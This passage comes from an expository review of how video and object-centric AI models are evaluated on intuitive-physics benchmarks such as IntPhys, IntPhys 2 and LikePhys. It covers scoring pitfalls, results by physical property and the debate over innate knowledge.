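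Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times on IntPhys 2 and reported the best run separately for each difficulty level and for the whole set. They warn that picking the maximum raises scores when the results are noisy. If a network performs at chance on 506 pairs, the best of 12 independent runs will average about 53.6%, close to the 53.75% that V-JEPA scored on the main set. The inflation is greater for smaller groups, and on 52 pairs the best of 12 would average about 61%. The real inflation is smaller than these estimates because runs of one network with slightly different settings resemble each other.

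The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of videos and report the score on another. Bordes and colleagues ran each model once on the held-out set, using the settings that had worked best on the main set. V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, scored 57.5% on the main set and 56.4% on the held-out one, so little of its modest lead over chance came from selecting the best settings. But when Su and colleagues ran V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2, they got 52%. The most likely explanation is that they used different settings, in which case the choice of settings changed the score by about as much as its whole lead over chance.

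### Untrained networks and the margin of error

An untrained baseline corrects for some of this if it goes through exactly the same procedure. Garrido and colleagues also chose the best context length for their 20 untrained networks, so the average of the 20 includes the gain from selection. The spread of their scores shows how high an untrained network can score by luck. On the continuity tests in GRASP, for example, five trained V-JEPA networks averaged 65% and the untrained ones 55%, which leaves ten points to explain rather than the fifteen points above chance.

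Beating the baseline shows that training made a difference, but not what the network learned. The baseline rules out only cues that work without learning. Training could still make a network more sensitive to a shallow correlate, such as the amount of motion, that a network with random weights hardly detects.

The number of pairs limits the precision of any score. For an accuracy *a* (as a fraction) on *n* independent pairs, the usual 95% confidence interval is approximately

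*a* ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 98/√*n* percentage points for *n* pairs. The IntPhys development set has 60 pairs per property, so its margin is nearly 13 points. A tester needs about 385 pairs to distinguish 55% from guessing, and about 2,400 to distinguish 52%. The formula fails near 0% and 100%, where it can produce impossible values, so Garrido and colleagues use bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw random samples from the results, with replacement, and measure how much the accuracy varies. This gives an interval of 95% to 99% for V-JEPA's 98% on the IntPhys development set.

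The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but two pairs from the same set of four share their scene. If a network always gets both right or both wrong, the 506 pairs in the main part of IntPhys 2 provide only as much information as 253 independent pairs, and the margin of error grows from 4.4 points to 6.2. Bootstrapping whole scenes instead of pairs would account for this. These intervals don't account for the choice of settings, which has to be dealt with separately.

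### Likelihood in place of surprise

A video diffusion model doesn't predict future frames from past ones. It generates a clip from a text description by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. During training, the network learns to predict the noise that engineers have added to real videos. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability to compare the two videos in a matched pair. It adds identical noise to both, has the model predict the noise, and averages the squared error for each video over ten noise levels. A low error means, roughly, that the model treats the video as likely. This is because the error gives an upper bound, up to a constant, on the negative logarithm of the video's probability, though comparing bounds is not quite the same as comparing probabilities.

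Yuan and colleagues call their measure the Plausibility Preference Error, the share of pairs in which the possible video does not get the lower error. It equals 100% minus pairwise accuracy, so guessing gives 50% and lower is better. Because the model processes the whole clip at once, the measure reflects how typical the clip looks as a whole rather than whether a later event contradicts a forecast.

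The benchmark has 12 rendered scenarios, including colliding balls, a swinging pendulum, draped cloth, running water and moving shadows, with ten variations of each. Every variation includes several possible and several impossible videos with the same camera, lighting, textures and shapes, and each possible video is compared with each impossible one. Of 12 models, the best was Hunyuan T2V with an error of 43.6%, meaning it got about 56% of pairs right. Wan2.1-14B and CogVideoX1.5-5B were just behind at 43.8%, and AnimateDiff was worst at 60.8%. Larger models tended to do better, and most of the models tested with more frames improved. Rewording the text description made no significant difference.

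Error rates well above 50% need an explanation, because a model that knew nothing about physics should get about half the pairs right. In the scenario with cloth waving in the wind, eight of the 12 models preferred the impossible video in more than three-quarters of the pairs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible events can be visually simpler than possible ones. In some of the impossible cloth videos, parts of the cloth freeze, and a still cloth is probably easier to denoise than a fluttering one. The same bias can lower the error rate in scenarios where the impossible video is busier. Untrained networks would help little here, since a model has to learn to remove noise before its denoising errors mean much. Using four videos that combine two beginnings with two endings protects better against this bias.

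The IntPhys development set has that design. On it, Hunyuan T2V had an average error of 30.5%, and the other models that Yuan and colleagues tried ranged from 43.6% to 51.1%, so at least one video generator did clearly better than guessing on well-matched videos.

Yuan and colleagues also checked whether the measure predicts how realistic a model's own videos look. Each model generated 120 clips, people rated the physics in them from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the models' ranking on these ratings with their ranking on the measure. Kendall's tau, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.44, meaning that the two rankings put about 72% of all pairs of models in the same order. An automatic judge called VideoPhy reached 0.39, but with only 12 models that difference means little. The measure had almost no correlation with ratings of visual beauty, so a good score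 does not simply reflect attractive videos. Computing it requires access to the model's noise predictions, which companies that sell closed models do not usually provide.

### Asking a language model

Multimodal language models, which accept video and answer in text, do not predict video either, so testers ask them questions. Garrido and colleagues showed the model both videos of a pair, told it that exactly one breaks the laws of physics, and asked which. They shuffled the order in case the model tended to pick the first or the second. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, did not pick one in about 10–15% of cases, for example answering that both videos were plausible, and they counted these answers as wrong. A model that fails to pick on 12% of pairs and guesses on the rest would therefore score 44% on average, instead of 50%.

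For Qwen2-VL, whose weights are public, they could also read the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as its answer. A probability is more informative than the answer alone, much as the size of a difference in surprise is more informative than its sign. The probabilities were often close to one half.

Bordes and colleagues asked the models about one video at a time, as they had with the human raters. The models could not process the ten introductory videos that the raters saw, so the researchers put more detail into the questions. One prompt was a short, open question about whether the objects behave plausibly. The other was a longer set of instructions, with one version requiring a "yes" or "no" answer and another requiring a single digit. All the prompts included an instruction to ignore the quality of the simulation. The wording had a large effect, and the best version for one model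 was not always the best for another. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with "yes" or "no" than with digits, and Qwen2.5-VL could not follow the instruction to answer with a digit at all. A low score can therefore reflect a problem with the answer format.

Bordes and colleagues also tested the models with 10, 30, 60 and 120 frames. Most did worse with more frames, although extra frames can only add information about the event. Some models gave different answers to the same question about the same video even with the randomness setting at zero, so the researchers ran each question at least twice. As with the predictive networks, the published score is the best across runs.

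Single questions also expose a bias towards one answer. *PhyDetEx* (2025) found that most of the models it tested tended to call videos plausible, whatever they showed. A model that always answers "plausible" scores 50% on a balanced set, but 80% when four-fifths of the videos are possible. *PhysMRV* (2026) guards against this by averaging the accuracies on possible and impossible videos. On the main set of IntPhys 2, which has 506 of each, this average equals ordinary accuracy and hides the bias. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) therefore also reports the gap between the two accuracies. A model that is right about 90% of the possible videos and 20% of the impossible ones has an accuracy of 55%, but the 70-point gap shows that it rarely detects a violation.

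Multiple-choice questions about what happened in a video avoid a plain yes or no, but their wording can give the answer away. *TRAVL* (2025) describes rewriting the wrong options in its ImplausiBench test until a language model that never saw the video could rarely guess the right one. This blind model serves the same purpose as an untrained baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, answered correctly for 41% of the implausible videos. However, the plausible videos are real footage, and image-to-video models generated the implausible ones from the same first frames, so the two sets differ in more than their physics.

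Scores for language models and predictive networks often appear side by side, as they do in Bordes and colleagues' main results. There, the predictive networks were scored on pairs of videos, whereas the language models had the harder task of judging single videos. When Bordes and colleagues scored the predictive networks on single videos too, the networks' scores moved even closer to chance.

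## How general video and language models do on object tests

In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues reported that V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of matched pairs from IntPhys. It had learned from ordinary videos, without labels or any built-in notion of an object. The other general-purpose systems in their comparison, including two large language models that accept video, did little better than untrained networks. IntPhys 2 came out later that year, and V-JEPA did little better than guessing on its harder scenes.

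### How V-JEPA learns

V-JEPA trains on clips of 16 frames, about three seconds of video. It divides a clip of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,568 patches, each covering 16 by 16 pixels and two frames. The training program then hides the same several large rectangles in every frame, so the network cannot copy the missing part from a neighbouring frame.

The encoder *f* turns the visible patches into a representation, and from that the predictor *p* computes representations for the hidden patches. A second encoder, the target encoder *g*, receives the complete clip and supplies the representations that *p* should have produced. The training error is

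‖ *p*(*f*(visible patches)) − *g*(hidden patches) ‖₁

where *g*(hidden patches) means the part of *g*'s output that belongs to the hidden patches. Training changes the weights of *f* and *p* to reduce this error, but leaves *g* alone. Instead, *g* follows *f* at a distance. After each step, every weight of *g* becomes

new *g* = *α* × old *g* + (1 − *α*) × *f*

with *α* starting at 0.998 and rising to 1. At first, *g* moves 0.2% of the way towards *f* at every step, and by the end it hardly moves at all.

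The slow copy guards against a failure called collapse. If training could adjust both encoders freely, they might produce the same list of numbers for every clip, and the error would be zero even though the network had learned nothing. Garrido and colleagues stop training after 90,000 steps of a 112,500-step schedule, because the encoders start to collapse when the adjustments become very small. By then V-JEPA has processed about 26 years of video, counting repeats.

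For a surprise test, the experimenter hides the later frames instead of rectangles and calculates the prediction error with the same formula. V-JEPA was not trained to predict entirely hidden frames, since part of every frame stayed visible during training.

### Results by property

The main V-JEPA model was trained on about two million videos: ten-second clips of activities such as kayaking, short clips of people doing things to objects, and long online tutorials. Garrido and colleagues then tested it without further training, and it got 98% of pairs right on the IntPhys development set, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which fills in hidden pixels rather than representations, and the language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only marginally above the untrained networks.

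The InfLevel average includes gravity and solidity, which V-JEPA cannot solve because it never receives the earlier clip that shows the cup or cylinder. If the three properties count equally, a network that scores at chance (50%) on those two needs 86% on object permanence to average 62%. The average is therefore low despite a fairly good result on object permanence, the only property the test can measure for such a network.

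For a closer look at each property, Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller version five times, on the tutorials alone, and compared it with 20 untrained networks of the same design:

| Test set | Property | Trained (average of 5) | Untrained (average of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% |
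| GRASP | support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| GRASP | colour constancy, solidity, collision | no significant gain | |
| InfLevel-lab | object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| InfLevel-lab | gravity, solidity | no significant gain | |

Support has the highest score, 98%, but some untrained networks also did very well on it by accident. The GRASP support videos probably contain a visible cue that training can strengthen, so this score is weaker evidence than the 86% on IntPhys.

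V-JEPA does well on tests where an object vanishes, jumps or changes shape, and badly on tests where two objects have to affect each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, none of which they tested. Interactions such as collisions may be too rare in the training videos, a few frames per second may be too few to follow them, or a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

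V-JEPA's pattern of results differs from that of infants. Infants under one year also fail to notice when an object changes colour out of view, but by five months at the latest they expect solid objects to block each other. A network with V-JEPA's pattern would probably fail the rotating-screen test, which depends on solidity as well as permanence.

### Hidden events and the comparison with people

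Half of the impossible events in IntPhys happen in plain view, but V-JEPA's high average on the private test set did not come from those alone. When scored by average surprise on matched videos, the flagship V-JEPA made no errors on visible violations of object permanence and erred on 0.56% of the hidden ones. The model therefore retains some information while the screen is up, whatever it uses to solve these pairs.

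Judging single videos is harder, and here the hidden events make a large difference. These are the error rates when V-JEPA's score is its maximum surprise, with 50% for guessing:

| Violation | V-JEPA, flagship | V-JEPA, smaller | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence, visible | 8.0% | 25.5% | 18.0% |
| Permanence, hidden | 28.1% | 47.8% | 30.0% |
| Continuity, visible | 7.8% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Continuity, hidden | 43.9% | 49.0% | 47.0% |

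Garrido and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA equals or exceeds human performance on every property. The results support this, but the human standard is low, because the online participants did only slightly better than chance on hidden continuity violations. Matching people on IntPhys therefore partly means failing on the same confusing videos. On IntPhys 2, where three people voted on each video, the majority was right about 96% of the time on the main set.

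### What the result depends on

Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA many times, changing one thing at a time. The method of hiding patches had little effect on IntPhys accuracy. Hiding a random 90% of the patches instead of large rectangles lowered accuracy on recognising actions by about 20 points, but lowered IntPhys accuracy by only about five. Hiding the last quarter of every clip as well, which gives the network practice in forecasting, made the IntPhys result slightly worse. Differences of this size are hard to interpret because five networks trained identically had a standard deviation of six to eight points on IntPhys.

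The choice of videos mattered much more. V-JEPA scored almost at chance when trained only on Something-Something, a collection of short clips of people doing things to objects. It scored above chance when trained on the activity clips, and best when trained on the tutorials. The tutorial collection is far larger, with about 15 years of video against three months for the other two together. But its size was not the main reason, because networks trained on a random 0.1% of the tutorials, or 128 hours, still got more than 70% right on every IntPhys property. Something-Something has at least as many hours, in some 200,000 clips of a few seconds each. The tutorials may help more because their scenes are long and continuous. When Garrido and colleagues trained on only a short stretch from the middle of every tutorial, performance fell more than when they used fewer tutorials but kept them whole.

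The 128 hours amount to about two weeks of an infant's waking life. Unlike an infant, the network went through the same hours about 2,000 times, because Garrido and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years.

Larger networks scored higher, though even one with 115 million weights scored above 85%. The larger version's advantage was mainly on single videos. On hidden permanence violations, the smaller network in the table above did barely better than guessing.

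### Scores on IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues tested eight models on the held-out part of IntPhys 2, using for each the settings that had worked best on the main part. All scores date from 2025. The table sets them beside the scores that the same paper gives for the first IntPhys:

| Model | What it predicts | First IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | learned representations | 87.2% | 56.4% |
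| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | learned representations | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | text | – | 53.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | text | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | text | – | 49.1% |
| Cosmos | codes that decode to pixels | 85.4% | 48.8% |
| People (majority of three) | | – | 92.4% |

The held-out part has 344 videos, or 172 pairs. V-JEPA 2's score of 56.4% means it got 97 pairs right. Guessing would get 86 right on average, and would get at least 97 about one time in twenty. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged single videos and got 193 of 344 right. That would be slightly stronger evidence than V-JEPA 2's result if the videos were independent, but each scene supplies four of them. Neither result shows that the model can detect the violations, and the order of the models in the table means very little. The 36-point gap to the human score is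 far too large to be due to chance.

Moving cameras and cluttered backgrounds do not explain the drop by themselves. V-JEPA 2 scored 54% even on the easy level of the main set, which has simple surroundings and brightly coloured shapes. On permanence with a fixed camera, the condition closest to the first IntPhys, it got 60% of 52 pairs right in its best run, while people made no errors. Bordes and colleagues think the longer hiding times are a major cause, since these networks process only a few seconds of video at once. V-JEPA 2's 75% on continuity with a moving camera is unusually high, but it is also the best of about a dozen runs on a small group of videos.

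The language models also did poorly on the old test, so IntPhys 2 did not reveal a new weakness in them. They might fail because the frames they receive don't show the event. Gemini, for example, takes one frame per second, and Bordes and colleagues had to lengthen the clips to give it enough frames.

Newer models can get a held-out score only through Meta FAIR's online leaderboard, *Physical Reasoning from Video*, which lists the same 92.44% for people. The 2025 scores don't establish how well models released since then perform. Two papers from 2026 use the public videos, so their results are hard to compare with held-out scores. *From Priors to Perception* tests video language models with yes-or-no questions about 16 frames from each main-set clip. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) trains small classifiers on the models' representations.

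### Whether predicting pixels fails

V-JEPA, which predicts learned representations, did better than VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, but this does not establish that a network has to predict learned representations to succeed. Garrido and colleagues wrote that their results do not show that a network trained to predict pixels cannot do the task. The two networks also differ in their training videos.

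Cosmos is the clearest evidence that a generative model can learn what the IntPhys pairs require. It scored 85.4% on the first IntPhys, almost level with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos predicts codes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a picture and rebuild it. Bordes and colleagues class it as a pixel predictor because the codes exist to generate video. The codes keep whatever information is needed to redraw the scene, so Cosmos's training, unlike V-JEPA's, does not favour abstract, predictable content.

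Predicting representations may still be the more efficient way to learn. Testing this would require two networks of equal size, trained on the same videos, that differ only in what they predict.

Further evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's internal representations, here whether a video is possible. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, trained probes on three video generators, using 60% of the videos for training and the rest for testing. To get a generator's internal state for a given video, they ran the generator backwards from the finished clip to noise. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, the probe on the generator WAN classified 81.3% of single videos correctly, compared with 71.4% for V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed codes that the generators start from did no better than chance, so the information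 arises as the generators remove noise.

Punzo and colleagues used IntPhys 2 with a strict score, which counts a scene as correct only if both possible videos get a higher plausibility score than both impossible ones. Random ranking achieves this one time in six, so the baseline is about 17% instead of 50%. The ranking of the networks depended on the probe. With a probe that could compare different moments of the clip, VideoMAE scored 73.9%, V-JEPA 2 66.0% and the generator LTX-Video 48.4%. The newer V-JEPA 2.1 scored 58.8%, so there is no sign of steady progress between versions. With the simplest kind of probe, which sees only an average over the clip, LTX-Video scored 49.7%, V-JEPA 2 38.6% and VideoMAE 31.4%.

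These scores look much better than the ones from prediction error, but the two methods test different things. A probe learns from labelled impossible videos, which infants and V-JEPA never get, and it can pick up any regularity that separates possible from impossible videos. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) therefore compares its probes with one that has only simple statistics of colour and frame-to-frame change. Even a sound probe result shows only that the network contains the information, which it may not use when it predicts what comes next. Probes do, however, weaken the case that video generators learn nothing about possible and impossible events.

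### Training on what children see

Internet tutorials are odd training data for a model of infant learning, because someone has chosen what to film, pointed the camera at it and edited the result. Su and colleagues therefore trained a V-JEPA network on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads for about two hours a week. They describe this as 0.01% of V-JEPA 2's training data, but the 1.73 million hours they give for V-JEPA 2 make it nearer 0.03%.

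When Su and colleagues tested networks on IntPhys 2, the network trained on SAYCam scored 50%, V-JEPA 2 scored 52%, a VideoMAE network trained on SAYCam scored 53%, and the V-JEPA network trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. They conclude that neither more video nor more childlike video seems to be enough for current designs, and that networks may also need information about the child's own movements and actions.

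Their experiment gives little support for this conclusion. With 506 pairs, none of the four scores differs reliably from 50%, and when every network scores near chance, the test cannot show which training videos are better. The network trained on 128 hours of tutorials had scored above 70% on every property of the first IntPhys, so it had learned something relevant that IntPhys 2 did not detect. The SAYCam network may have too, and testing it on the first IntPhys would have been more informative.

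Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) got much better results from similar data in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They used BabyView, which contains 868 hours of head-camera recordings from 34 children aged about five months to five years, or roughly three months of waking life. Their network, BabyZWM, receives one complete frame and a random 10% of the patches from a second frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. Because the first frame shows what everything looks like, the patches from the second mainly add information about how things have moved. BabyZWM predicts pixels, so its results are another reason not to dismiss pixel prediction.

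Aw and colleagues extract information from the trained network without labelled examples by changing its input slightly and observing how the prediction changes. For example, to find the outline of a cup, they shift one small patch of the cup and let the network predict the next frame. Whatever moves with the patch belongs to the same object.

BabyZWM did well on four kinds of test:

- In tracking how points move between two frames of real video, it was competitive with networks trained on labelled examples for that purpose.
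- It chose the more distant of two points more than 90% of the time, using a pair of images like those from two eyes.
- It outlined objects about as well as several networks trained on human-drawn outlines, though slightly worse than the best of them.
- It came close to 100% on almost all categories of a new test of short physical events, in which a hand moves one object and a second object may move with it.

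The physics test is easy compared with IntPhys. BabyZWM is given the hand's final position, and its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame is. In effect, it has to do better than predicting that nothing moves. Aw and colleagues state that the test does not cover object permanence, because the network works with two frames and has no memory of earlier events. They name permanence as a task for later versions.

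A second network learned from only 132 hours of one child's recordings and performed similarly on most tests. Results changed little when Aw and colleagues showed the recordings only once, in order of the child's age, and shuffled them only within each day. This training is much closer to a child's experience than 2,000 passes through the same tutorials.

### What this says about innateness

Garrido and colleagues argue that V-JEPA acquired an understanding of intuitive physics through a general learning principle, so core knowledge does not need to be hardwired. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that, at least in simple scenes, a system can learn from video what it needs to tell the possible events in IntPhys from the impossible ones. V-JEPA had no built-in representation of objects, and the untrained networks failed, while the trained ones solved almost all IntPhys pairs, including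 those with hidden events.

The same experiments limit the claim. After training on 15 years of tutorial videos, V-JEPA showed no reliable sign of expecting solid objects to block each other, a principle that core knowledge theorists consider basic. Defenders of core knowledge can reasonably point out that infants expect this after a few months of experience. V-JEPA's failure on IntPhys 2 is weaker evidence for their view, because a network with a three-second memory would fail that test even with the right principles built in.

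The opposite argument, that visual data alone may not suffice, has a similar weakness, because it infers from the failure of particular networks that the videos lack the necessary information. Aw and colleagues' results make that inference doubtful. On their physics test, V-JEPA 2 came close to 100% after its usual training but not after training on the BabyView recordings, while BabyZWM succeeded after training on those recordings. At least for short physical events, the children's videos contained enough information, and the results differed because of how the networks learned from them. No comparable result exists yet for objects that stay out of sight.

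Aw and colleagues take a position between the two camps, which they call architectural nativism. On this view, the network's structure, its learning rule and the procedures for reading out answers are innate, and everything the network represents about the world comes from experience. They present their results as a challenge to strong nativism, which holds that infants are born with extensive knowledge of the world itself. But the boundary between innate procedures and innate knowledge is less sharp than this suggests. A procedure that nudges one patch and groups whatever moves with it has a definition of an object built into it, as something whose parts move together, and Spelke might well call that definition core knowledge.

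The children's ages also make it hard to draw conclusions about infants. The SAYCam recordings begin at six months and the BabyView recordings at about five, but infants pass the rotating-screen test at five months, and some at three and a half. At ten waking hours a day, an infant of three and a half months has had about 1,000 hours of visual experience, more than either collection contains. A network trained on recordings from the first months of life would be a fairer test of what infants could have learned by watching.

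## How models that represent objects separately do

V-JEPA and BabyZWM receive video as a grid of patches that doesn't mark where one object ends and another begins. An object-centric model keeps a separate representation for each object, so it uses different sets of numbers to describe a ball and the screen in front of it. These models differ widely in how much knowledge about objects their designers build in. ADEPT has the most and contains a physics simulator. The most recent models have to find the objects in a video without any labels.

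### A simulator that tracks many guesses

*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, including Spelke, 2019) describes ADEPT, a model designed to reason about objects the way its designers think infants do. Its perception module finds the outline of each object in a frame and estimates the object's position, size, rotation and velocity. The module uses only two shapes, a large thin box for screens and an ellipsoid for everything else, so it represents a toy cube and a toy duck of the same size in nearly the same way.

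The reasoning module keeps a set of guesses, called particles, about the whole scene. Each particle lists the objects and their movements, including any object behind a screen. For every new frame, the module does three things:

1. It moves each particle forward with a physics engine, like those in video games, adding some random variation.
2. It compares each particle with what the perception module has found, and gives it more weight the better the outlines overlap.
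3. It draws a new set of particles, copying those with high weights and dropping most of the others.

This procedure is called a particle filter. When a ball rolls behind a screen, the engine continues to simulate its motion in the particles. The perception module no longer detects the ball, but particles that place it behind the screen do not lose weight as a result, because the module accounts for hidden objects.

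If the ball really vanished, an ordinary physics engine would leave the module with no particle that matched the scene. Smith and colleagues therefore let the engine randomly change an object's velocity or whether it exists, with very low probability. In a few particles, the ball may then disappear or stop for no reason.

The surprise at time *t* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the particles together gave to the new observation:

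surprise(*t*) = −log Σ *w*(*m*) × *p*(observation | particle *m*)

where *w*(*m*) is the weight of particle *m*, and the weights add up to 1. Take 1,000 particles of equal weight at the moment when the screen comes down and shows an empty floor. In 998 of them the ball is still there, and in two it has gone. Suppose that an empty floor has a probability of 0.001 if there is a ball and 0.9 if there is none. The total is 0.998 × 0.001 + 0.002 × 0.9, or about 0.0028, and the surprise is 5.9. If the ball had been there, with the two probabilities the other way round, the surprise would have been 0.1. After the empty floor, the two particles without a ball carry 64% of the weight, so most of the new particles will have no ball in them either. The module has registered the violation and adjusted to it.

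Smith and colleagues scored each video by the highest surprise it produced. They tested ADEPT on eight scenarios from infant research, each with one to three control events. Two of the scenarios are versions of the rotating screen, one ending when the screen has swung through the object and the other continuing until the screen swings back and shows the object intact. The training videos contained a small set of other objects that moved freely and never collided, so the network could not have learned what the test scenes usually look like.

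Smith and colleagues also tested adults and several networks without object representations. ADEPT was the only model to distinguish violations from control events above chance in all eight scenarios, and it often did as well as the adults. The adults reported how surprised they were, so this compares ADEPT with adult judgement, not with infants' looking times.

ADEPT's physics engine enforces the rules that objects persist and that they block each other, so the model only had to learn to recognise objects in a picture. Its success is evidence that these expectations, combined with quite crude perception, are enough to reproduce people's judgements on such scenes. The crude perception may even make ADEPT a better model of infants, who are slow to notice changes in an object's appearance. In other ways, ADEPT's knowledge is too general for a model of infants. Infants react to a tall object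 disappearing behind a short screen about ten months before they react to one disappearing inside a short tube, and an engine that applies solidity everywhere cannot explain the delay.

### Learning the physics from masks

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes PLATO, a model that works without a simulator. PLATO receives each frame of a rendered video together with masks that mark the pixels of every object. One part of the network compresses each masked object into a short list of numbers, its object code. Another part predicts the next codes from the earlier ones, taking into account how the objects may affect one another. The network learns how objects behave from training videos that show only ordinary events.

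They tested PLATO on five concepts from their Physical Concepts set:

- continuity
- object persistence, their name for object permanence
- solidity
- unchangeableness, meaning that an object keeps features such as its shape
- directional inertia, meaning that a moving object does not change direction without a cause

Piloto and colleagues tested persistence with sets of two possible and two impossible videos, each 15 frames long. PLATO's measured surprise was higher for the impossible videos on all five concepts. A comparison model that encoded each frame as a whole, without object codes, did much worse. PLATO still showed the effects after training on only about 28 hours of video.

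The psychologist Susan Hespos, who was not involved, told Scientific American that learning from experience goes "only so far" and that the model built on infant research did far better. The comparison supports her view for these networks and this amount of training, but it is less clear whether the separate codes or the masks made the difference. A mask marks which pixels belong together, which is a large part of what a general video network has to work out for itself. To show that the separate codes matter, a researcher would have to give the same masks to a network that mixes everything into one code. The masks also make it misleading to compare PLATO's 28 hours with the 128 hours of unlabelled tutorials that were enough for V-JEPA on IntPhys.

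### Inferring a cause that nobody has seen

ADEPT and PLATO predict what should happen next, but some events make sense only if the viewer supposes that something was there all along. Infants who had seen two tall rabbits were not surprised when no rabbit appeared in the screen's window, because a second rabbit explained the event. *X-VoE* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test set built around this kind of explanation.

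In one of its scenarios, a ball rolls behind a wall and either comes out on the far side or bounces back. The videos come in three settings:

| Setting | What the viewer sees | Ideal pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | whether a block stands in the way, before the ball arrives | 100% |
| Hypothetical | only the wall and the ball | 50% |
| Explicative | the wall and the ball, then the wall lifts | 100% |

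In the hypothetical setting, both outcomes are possible, because there may or may not be a block behind the wall. In the explicative setting, the wall is lifted at the end to show whether there is a block. If the ball bounced back and there is no block, the video is impossible, but a viewer can know this only by working backwards from the last frames. The other scenarios cover collisions, permanence and continuity, with 1,000 pairs of videos per setting.

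Dai and colleagues also built XPL, a model that extends PLATO. It too receives masks, along with each pixel's distance from the camera. When an object is out of sight, its mask is empty, and an extra module fills in the missing code from what happens before and after. Training adjusts this module so that the filled-in objects make the motion predictable. For example, if a ball bounces back from behind a wall, a block behind the wall would make the bounce predictable, so training favors filling one in.

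XPL's surprise score has two parts, which measure how much the real frames differ from a picture drawn from the inferred objects, and how much those objects differ from the ones that the learned physics predicts. Once the wall has lifted on an empty floor, XPL cannot keep both low. Inferring a block would explain the bounce, but the picture would then show a block that is not in the real frames. Without the block, the learned physics does not predict the bounce.

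XPL, PLATO and an ordinary video predictor called PhyDNet all did well in the predictive setting. Only XPL consistently scored above 50% in the explicative setting. PhyDNet came close to the ideal 50% in the hypothetical setting, but it scored about the same in the explicative setting, so it was probably guessing in both. Dai and colleagues also compared impossible videos with possible ones from other scenes. In this comparison, XPL clearly beat PLATO on collision, blocking and permanence, but not on continuity.

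XPL was still far from the ideal in several cases, including the hypothetical settings for collision and continuity. Part of the problem may be the pairwise accuracy measure, which, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, ignores the size of a difference. If a model's surprise were always slightly higher for one hypothetical outcome, the model would score 0% or 100% instead of 50%. Dai and colleagues also trained XPL on 100,000 scenes with the same structure as the tests, so its success is weaker evidence of general knowledge than ADEPT's success with unfamiliar objects and scenes.

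### Finding objects without masks

Ordinary video does not come with masks. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way for a network to divide a picture into objects by itself. The network has a fixed number of slots, each a list of numbers that starts out random and can stand for any object. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of patch representations, and the network then runs through four steps, usually three times.

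First, it compares every patch *i* with every slot *j*:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = key(patch *i*) · query(slot *j*) / √*D*

Key and query are learned functions that convert patches and slots, respectively, into lists of *D* numbers. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so *M* is high when the patch and the slot match.

Second, the network turns these match scores, called logits, into weights that add up to 1 across the slots:

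*A*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*M*(*i*, *j*)) / Σ exp(*M*(*i*, *l*)), summed over all slots *l*

Suppose a patch of a red ball has a logit of 2 for the first slot and 0 for the second. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12, so the first slot gets most of the patch.

Third, the network averages the patches for each slot, using the weights:

*u*(*j*) = Σ *A*(*i*, *j*) × value(patch *i*) / Σ *A*(*i*, *j*), summed over all patches *i*

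Value is another learned conversion. Finally, a small learned network combines the slot's old content with *u*(*j*). The first slot now resembles the red ball more closely, so it should match the ball's patches better in the next round. If the logits moved to 4 and 0, the slot's weight on the patch would rise from 0.88 to 0.98.

The second step divides the picture among the slots. Each patch's weights add up to 1 across the slots, so when one slot's weight on a patch rises, the total weight of the others falls. In standard attention, the weights add up to 1 across the patches instead, so every slot could put most of its weight on the same bright ball.

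None of these steps defines an object. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, the network uses the masks to combine the pictures into one image, and training reduces the difference between that image and the original. Slots probably come to stand for objects because each slot can hold only limited information, and one coherent thing is easier to describe than scattered pieces of several.

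Locatello and colleagues compared the resulting division with the true one using the adjusted Rand index, which is 100% for a perfect match and about 0% for a random one. On rendered pictures of up to six simple solid shapes, slot attention scored 98.8%, while a network that filled its slots through ordinary layers scored 60.4%.

### Carrying slots through a video

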